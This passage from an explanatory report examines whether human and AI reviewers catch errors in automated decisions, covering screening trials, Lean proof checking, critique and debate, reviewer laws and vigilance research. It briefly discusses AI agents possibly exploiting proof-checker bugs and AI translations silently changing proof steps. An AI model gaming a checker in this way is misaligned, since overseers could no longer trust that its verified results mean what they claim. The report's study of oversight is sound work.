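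MASAI is convincing partly because its measure of error did not depend on the reviewers' opinion. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, whereas an honest claimant whom DWP turned down may never show up in its figures. A radiologist also read every examination in the trial, including those the AI system confidently got wrong, so the results do not support leaving low-risk scans to the system alone. They also do not show how much of the benefit came from routing and how much from the system's help with detection.

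If no one reads the low-risk cases, the organisation needs to combine routing with a random sample of the cases it did not refer. Otherwise it cannot learn how many errors the system made with high confidence. The rule of three applies to this sample too. The organisation should draw it separately, because a sample of the referred cases provides no information about the others.

### Proofs that a machine can check

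Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians have taken this furthest with languages such as Lean. They write a proof in such detail that a small program, the *kernel*, can test every step against fixed rules, so a person no longer has to review the reasoning.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which one person reading a line every ten seconds would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read. One independently written kernel checked it in under half an hour (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib,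 and others who work with Lean certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

They could do this because they had divided the job into parts. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. The communities still had to make sure that it proved the right statement. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have changed it to fit the proof. The communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

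They also had to know which axioms, or statements assumed without proof, the proof relied on. A dishonest or careless author could add the conclusion itself as an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found in a separate check that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

With the checker, review of the proof is no longer limited by reviewers' time or, more surprisingly, by their knowledge. Mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true before they could understand why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for them with the help of AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

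Reviewers still need to be able to judge whether the statement being proved is the one intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version in code that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless because no one could prove the false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karazoupis deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring that two primes add up to the target, he used a subtraction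 that stops at zero, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the statement he wrote.

A reader who knows Lean could spot either trick in a few lines, but a statement can rest on many definitions. Xena describes a computer-checked proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and in November 2026 the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Checking the definitions is much less work than checking the whole proof, but somebody still has to do it. The code may also leave out a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and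 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

People may also want to rely on the written argument that accompanies a formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two can differ. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds if the kernel accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a sound one without flagging the change. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who learns the method from the paper or builds on its intermediate steps. Similarly, when any machine gives an answer with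 an explanation, checking the answer does not verify the explanation.

The kernel itself can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in the official kernel and also got past a slightly outdated version of an independent checker through an unrelated bug. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He has not seen an agent do so without being asked to.

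Breitner's answer was a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness, which Claude wrote under his supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug would now have to survive in both programs, although the arrangement looks circular. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what users still have to trust, including the consistency of set theory and the compiler that turns the checker into a running program. To guard against a faulty compiler, Breitner had AI translate the checker into a second programming language. The part people still have to trust is much smaller than 17 million lines, and many people who did not write the proof have examined it.

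Few decisions about people's lives allow this kind of check, because nobody can write down the statement to prove. A computer can verify that Cigna's system compared the codes correctly, but not that a treatment was medically unnecessary. DWP could have a program confirm that an advance is within the legal limit, but the program could not prove that the claimant is honest. Mechanical checks can cover only parts of these decisions, such as the arithmetic, the eligibility rules or a hard limit like those that automatically shut down a nuclear reactor. Software falls in between, because programmers can test it automatically, but only for situations that somebody thought of.

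### AI systems that review other AI systems

Where no formal standard exists, another AI system might review the outputs or help a person review them. This is part of *scalable oversight*, the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

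In *critique*, a second model looks for faults in an output and a person judges the faults it reports. Suppose a model drafts a forty-page tax assessment that counts one allowance twice. An official might need a day to find the mistake but only a minute to confirm it once a critic points to the two lines. Critique therefore saves time, and it can also help a reviewer who would never have found the error alone but can recognise it once it is pointed out. It does not help with errors the reviewer still could not recognise, such as a missed early tumour that a radiologist cannot see on the scan even when the critic marks it.

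A critic will also object to correct outputs. If a system errs in 1% of 10,000 outputs, and a critic objects to 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, it would raise 90 justified objections and 495 unjustified ones. The reviewer would have 585 outputs to look at instead of 10,000, but would have to reject about five out of six objections. A reviewer who accepts an unjustified objection because it is well written would make the decisions worse.

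In *debate*, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that a false answer needs a false step somewhere, that the opponent will find it, and that the dispute will narrow to something the judge can check, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in a file. This works only if the disputed point becomes small enough for the judge to check and the judge responds to the evidence rather than to the better speaker. There is reason to doubt that judges will do so, since clinicians followed wrong antidepressant advice when it came with an easy explanation, though they heard only one side. Debate also fails when both models share a mistaken belief, because neither will attack it.

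Both methods depend on AI systems being able to tell good work from bad without a formal test, which is not a safe assumption. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it on 135 AI safety research proposals written by a model and scored by ten researchers in the field. At first, researchers who had read the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the remaining 92 comparisons 77% of the time.

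The best model Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, and the worst model did so in about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. It scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. Changing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to, and they did 17 points better on a small set of pairs when the question was removed.

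The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds while each model judged alone. Models might also do better if they could debate each other. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will turn out to be useful. *TASTE* shows that a model can be highly capable in other ways and still be a poor judge of work that has no agreed standard, but it does not show that AI review fails in general. A model might be far better at finding a double-counted allowance than at judging a research plan.

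### Who checks the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer also needs checking, as does any system added to check it. Adding reviewers can still help if their errors are independent. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 4%. If they miss the same errors, they still miss 20%, and the organisation may feel safer because two systems agreed. Yorke's 191 shared errors came from eight versions of one model, which is the arrangement an organisation would get by asking a model to review its own work under a different prompt. Models from different companies might share fewer errors, but an organisation should measure this on its own cases before relying on it.

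Lean's users could stop adding checkers once they had reached a short statement and a small program that people could examine. An AI reviewer offers no such stopping point unless its objections rest on facts that a person can look up. An organisation can, as with any other reviewer, measure its catch rate on planted errors and on old cases whose outcome is known. It can then have people investigate a random sample of the outputs that the AI reviewer passed. This is expensive but possible for tax assessments or mammograms. For work like the research proposals, the organisation would first face the same problem as the statistics tutors, who had no agreed standard.

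## The case for a human who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

An organisation may have good reason to keep a human reviewer who catches almost no errors. When a claimant loses a benefit, an official can explain the decision, hear what the file leaves out, and make an exception. If people are entitled to this, the share of errors caught measures only part of the value of review.

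### What a reviewer can do besides catching errors

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a person can play in an automated process. One is to correct errors, and another is to stop the system or take over when it fails. Most of the rest have little to do with accuracy. A person may give the reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the people it affects, carry the legal liability, or slow the process down. Some people are there only to prove that somebody was involved, or because a government wants to preserve jobs.

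Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want a person to fill, because someone suited to one role may be useless in another. A clerk who is good at explaining decisions may not know how to find a fault in a model. They also warn, in a passage EDPS quotes, that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", for instance when people slow down a fast system and their bias makes it inconsistent.

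Mercy is the clearest example of a value unrelated to error. Suppose a man misses a deadline because his wife is dying, and a program stops his benefit, as the rules require. An official who restores the benefit has not corrected an error, so an organisation that counted errors would record a false override. Managers who judged reviewers only by their catch rate and false override rate would unintentionally discourage mercy.

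In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to have a human decide: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to treat them as individuals, and harm to others. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system built to respect fair procedure, privacy and equality.

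Much of this is persuasive. People often give reasons they thought of after deciding, and a hurried official may take in less of an objection than an online form would. A program can also redo a decision with corrected facts in a second. But a form collects only the kinds of objection its designers expected, and the man with the dying wife may find no box for his. His case supports a right to reach a person on appeal more than a right to have a person make every decision. Even that right to appeal mostly helps people with the time and confidence to use it.

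### Blame without control

The case for holding someone responsible is weaker if the organisation picks the wrong person. Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

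The aftermath of the Uber crash in Arizona fits this description fairly well. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. Only the safety driver was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she was watching a television show, but Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people do badly, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

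The threat of blame can also make reviewers worse at their work. As EDPS points out, they may not override a recommendation for fear that it will later prove right. A reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation shares the blame with the machine, but one who overrides a right recommendation is solely to blame. Reviewers who want to avoid blame will therefore accept the recommendation whenever they are unsure. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the EU requires a person who can override the system, while workplaces penalise people who do so.

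Sometimes the supposed overseers have no power over the decision. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and the EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but its members could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so it would have been unreasonable to hold them responsible for the grades.

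These points are compatible with having someone answer for the decision, but they suggest choosing the person who approved the system, who could have ordered tests, hired more reviewers or refused to buy it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions lead to the same conclusion. That person need not have seen the individual decisions, as long as they had real control over how the organisation made them.

### What survives when the reviewer cannot understand the output

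A reviewer's limited knowledge of a model does the most damage to the reasons they can give. An official who does not know why a model gave someone a high score can only repeat that it did. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August 2026 draft that the state has since revised, would have put an organisation in breach if it could not explain how an automated output influenced a decision. However, the draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason for refusing someone. An applicant given this reason still does not know whether another year in the job would have changed the result, and the employee who sends the letter may not know either. A reviewer can always set the output aside, decide from the evidence and give their own reasons, but the organisation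 then loses any information in the output that the reviewer did not have.

The case for a hearing is stronger, at least for factual errors. If a claimant shows that the income on file belongs to someone else, an official can correct it and run the model again without knowing how it works. But the official can do little about an objection that the model treats people like the claimant unfairly. Colorado's new statute similarly lets people correct false personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores".

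An official needs even less understanding of the machine to show mercy. The official who restores the man's benefit needs to know about his wife and have the authority to make exceptions. But mercy is only possible where there is something to forgive or waive, so it cannot help with a scan that may show a tumour. It is also risky where the output concerns danger to other people. From 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to EDPS, officers often followed it although the decision was formally theirs. An officer who showed leniency to a suspect with a high rating, and could not judge whether the rating was sound, would not know how much risk they were accepting for potential victims.

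A reviewer who rejects an output they cannot judge is only guessing, but refusing to take part in a whole scheme can be reasonable with much less knowledge than judging a single output requires. A Robodebt employee who kept meeting people whose payslips contradicted their debt notices could see that something was wrong without understanding the calculation. The employee needed enough contact with the people affected to notice the pattern, and protection from losing their job for reporting it.

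### When European law treats a decision as automated

Under most of the legal tests, whether special protections apply depends on whether a person was really involved in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

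In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from adding a person just to avoid the word "solely", a loophole that Green later criticised. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The guidelines set no standard for how long a review should take and do not address whether the reviewer could recognise a wrong output.

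In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe the woman no explanation and the lender would not have the information to give one. The ruling depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, not on the time, competence or authority of the lender's staff.

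The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. This is good evidence that the score decided the outcome, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the lender's review, because staff who nearly always follow the scores may be careless or may have found few mistakes in them.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It treated some of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including Ola's calculation of fraud scores and Uber's closing of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff in Kraków had reviewed the closures, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and the drivers had had no chance to be heard. So a company in this position has to produce evidence that its review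 was real. The judges did not ask for evidence that the staff could tell fraud from an innocent pattern of trips, although this would have mattered most to a wrongly accused driver.

The EDPS recommends going further than these rulings, though it says it is not interpreting the law. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it thinks the organisation should presume that the system is acting alone and design the oversight accordingly.

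### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

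These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, and McClune writes that most global companies now have until December 2027. She also complains that nobody says how to meet or enforce the requirement for a competent person. Article 14 does set out in some detail what the overseer must be able to do, but her complaint is fair about how anyone would prove that an overseer can do it.

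Article 14 comes closer than the GDPR to requiring that reviewers be able to detect errors, because systems must let people detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". But most wrong outputs are none of these. The Mayo Clinic's model misses more than a quarter of early pancreatic cancers when it is working as expected. Radiologists trained to notice when the model breaks down might still be unable to find any of the cancers it normally misses.

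Britain has relaxed its version of the GDPR. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, replaced the old Article 22 and allow organisations to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The articles don't specify how much time, competence or authority a reviewer needs, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

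Organisations have to get practical detail from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, still cites the old Article 22 but asks for more evidence than either version of the law. Reviewers should have suitable qualifications and training, a manageable caseload, and enough independence to influence senior managers. The organisation should log each override with the reason for it. It should also set a sample size, a target accuracy rate and a tolerance for errors, but these are for testing the AI system, not the reviewer.

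Two of the toolkit's optional suggestions do concern the reviewer's own errors. One is to use tools that find mistakes reviewers have introduced, which could reveal false overrides. The other is "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information if they disagree with the AI. The toolkit's wording is unclear, but the purpose seems to be to check whether reviewers stick to a sound judgement. This would test their independence more than their ability to find errors.

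### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado has gone furthest in making organisations prove that a review was real. In 2026 its legislature replaced a broad law against discrimination by AI with narrower rules about transparency, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

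Companies could easily respond that a manager made the decision and only glanced at the score. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a person keeps full authority over the decision. The attorney general did nearly the opposite when he consulted in August on two standards for judging whether a score had influenced a decision. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the standards differed mainly in how hard it would be for a company to show that the score had no influence.

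He adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) describes how they work in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If an employer looks at a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. The decision-maker must have had expertise in the subject, the authority to conduct their own review, and the time reasonably necessary to do so. Evidence that the employer has sometimes decided against the output also helps.

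The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without checking anything else cannot rebut it. Hiding the score from the manager, as DWP does with its employees, might avoid the presumption for that decision. But if the employer uses the score to choose whom the manager interviews, the score has already influenced the outcome for the candidates who weren't chosen for an interview.

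The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the decision was wrong. If the law covers it, a rejected applicant can ask for a "meaningful human review". The statute requires a trained reviewer with the power to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, must not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind the output. Staney adds that the employer must complete the review within 45 days and may not use AI to assist in it.

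The ban on AI assistance protects the reviewer's independence, but it also seems to rule out critique by a second model. Reviewers may be tempted to break the ban when they are busy. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

Another weakness is that the employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a competent person would need days to check a tool's outputs, a company could argue that checking them is unreasonable. The statute also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, so a model like DWP's might well fall outside it.

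It is also unclear when anyone will enforce the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. Staney reports that the rules are not yet final and that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The attorney general has also said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least a year before the duties apply.

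California's rules take effect on the same day, but a company can avoid them more easily. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. A tool is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who ranks applicants with an AI tool and then reads each file might be exempt in California, while in Colorado the recruiter's employer would start from the presumption that the ranking mattered.

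### Whether any of these laws tests for error detection

| Source of the test | Time | Competence | Authority | Ability to detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 with the 2018 guidelines | No standard | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | Not tested |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No standard | Competence and training | Can disregard, reverse or stop | System must let people notice anomalies |
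| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No standard | No standard | No standard | Not tested |
| ICO audit toolkit | Manageable caseload | Qualifications and training | Independent, can influence senior managers | Optional "mystery shopping" |
| California | No standard | Can interpret the output | Can make or change the decision | Not tested |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Time reasonably necessary | Expertise in the subject | Can conduct an independent review | Past disagreement counts as evidence |
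| Colorado, review on request | 45-day deadline | Training | Can approve, change or override | Not tested |

None of these tests requires an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch. Time, competence and authority are conditions for good review, and an inspector can check them from rotas, training records and job descriptions. But an experienced radiologist with an hour for each scan and full authority to overrule the model would satisfy an inspector on all three, and could still miss tumours that only the model can detect. Inspectors applying these laws can identify a reviewer who lacks time or information, but they are much less likely to notice when a reviewer, especially a well-qualified one, doesn't know enough to judge the outputs.

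A reviewer's past disagreement with a tool, which Colorado considers, is a poor test of whether the reviewer can detect errors. Suppose one in fifty of a tool's rejections is wrong, and a manager reviews 100 of them. Even a manager who recognised every error would have a 13% chance of finding none, and so no disagreement to show. A careless manager who reversed two rejections at random would have a record of disagreement, although each reversal would have a 98% chance of being a mistake. The employer's record of overrides is useful only if somebody later finds out which were right.

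Lawmakers may have avoided requiring a measured catch rate because many organisations could not produce a reliable one. If a reviewer found 16 out of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Colorado's law, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, applies to organisations of every size, including charities. An organisation that hires five people a year could not do even that much testing, but a large insurer, a government department or a company that sells the same screening tool to hundreds of small employers could. Colorado already requires such sellers to give their customers instructions for human review. It could also require them to report how many errors reviewers caught when following those instructions.

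## Whether people notice when reliable automation goes wrong

None of the laws on human review makes an organisation measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but psychologists have been counting missed errors since the 1940s. They usually ask volunteers to monitor something, often with a machine that does part of the job, and make the machine fail at unpredictable moments. Many experiments also include a comparison group that does the same job without the machine, or with no other tasks. If the comparison group finds nearly every failure, the other volunteers presumably had the knowledge and information to find them too, and missed them for some other reason. Without such a comparison, a missed error might just mean the task was too hard.

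### Watching for something rare

People miss rare events even when they have no machine to rely on. In the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft missed more and more signs of German submarines as a patrol went on, although they were extensively trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he designed the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved one step round a plain white surface every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, it skipped a step. The volunteer had to report each skip, which took no expertise to recognise.

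According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then fell more slowly. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tasks, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research when she wrote that people can keep effective watch for only about half an hour, but the measured declines are milder than that suggests. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, plots three early experiments. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% of signals in one of them, and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two.

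Mackworth's volunteers recovered completely after a half-hour break, so they had not lost the ability to see a skip. A telephone call halfway through a two-hour session, encouraging them to try harder, also sharply improved their performance. The call may have worked mainly as an interruption, since *The vigilance decrement* reports that Mackworth found no effect from urging people to be especially attentive.

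Psychologists still disagree about what deteriorates. Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from everything else, or may want more evidence before speaking up. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. For a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false override rate *f*, *sensitivity* is *d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a normal curve. The reviewer's *criterion* is −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)], which is higher when they demand more evidence before calling an output wrong. A rise in the criterion alone lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, while a decline in sensitivity alone lowers the catch rate and raises the false override rate.

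In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, and in the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lower sensitivity. The dispute continues, although *The vigilance decrement* describes recent challenges to the idea that sensitivity falls, partly because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. People may also stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither signals nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a real change in criterion or sensitivity.

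### Missing rare targets in plain view

A skipped step is over in a second, whereas a benefits file or an X-ray stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives this difference as a reason why the older results might not apply to breast cancer screening, where only three or four women in every thousand have the disease. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether people searching pictures for a target are more likely to miss it when it is rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their main result was that people missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them.

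People find 93% of targets when targets are common, so they could presumably have found most of the ones they missed when targets were rare. Expertise does not remove the problem. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and American airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare, and answered "no target" sooner. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say earlier research has consistently found that people need stronger evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues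 (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses of attention, after an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

A more reliable system makes fewer errors, and reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. An organisation that measures the catch rate on a batch full of planted errors will therefore probably get too high a figure.

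However, a stricter criterion can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer who is used to seeing many errors catches 93% of them and wrongly changes 7% of the right outputs. The system then improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewer becomes more cautious and catches only 70% of errors. If their sensitivity has not changed, they now wrongly change only about 0.8% of the right outputs. In 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, they miss 30 errors and wrongly change about 75 right outputs. With the old criterion, they would have missed 7 errors and wrongly changed 693 right outputs. The stricter criterion therefore leaves about 105 wrong decisions instead of 700, though having no review would have left 100. The old criterion would be better only if a missed error did more than about 27 times as much harm as a wrong change, as it might if the error were a missed tumour or bomb.

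The effect may also be weaker in offices than in laboratories. Caruso and colleagues describe tasks, such as spotting road hazards, in which people became more cautious about rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. The feedback presumably taught them how rare the targets were. Many reviewers never find out how their decisions turned out, so they may have a poorer idea of how rarely the system is wrong.

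### When a machine does the watching

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty volunteers ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did two tasks by hand, keeping a marker on a target and managing the fuel. An automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and the volunteers were supposed to notice and deal with any it missed.

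For some volunteers, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. Volunteers whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose routine varied detected 82%. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which watching for malfunctions was the only task. Detection was nearly perfect and did not depend on whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. People could therefore see the malfunctions and knew what to look for. Having three tasks made detection harder, but volunteers with the variable routine still found most of its failures under that workload. Detection was poor with the constant routine in the first experiment because people had other work and no new reason to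 check the routine.

This effect occurred even with a routine in the constant condition that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Managers who worry about complacency only when a system is almost perfect may therefore start too late. But near-perfect detection in the second experiment suggests that a reviewer with no other tasks can do well, at least for half an hour.

In this simulation the routine failed many times in a session, which almost no company would tolerate from a real system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure. Volunteers were less likely to notice it when they had other tasks than when they only monitored, and those with other tasks were less likely to notice it late in the session than early on. This test is closer to conditions in a well-run plant, but each volunteer can catch or miss only one failure, so it gives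 a less precise estimate of how often people miss failures.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Parasuraman's volunteers had to notice that the machine had failed to act, but automation can also tell people to do the wrong thing. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied the errors people make in each situation, which they called omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The others had only the instruments. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the instruments never were.

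The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The events were the same in both groups, so the students with the aid almost certainly could have noticed them. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

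There is no equivalent comparison for the wrong instructions, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. But the correct information was on the same screen, and every student with the aid remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate. They also underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Many organisations warn reviewers that a system is fallible, but these students already believed that their aid was. People can evidently know that a system makes mistakes without knowing when to look for one. The students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

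Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. An organisation that looked only at the total would see the improvement but might never notice that people had let through about half of the aid's errors.

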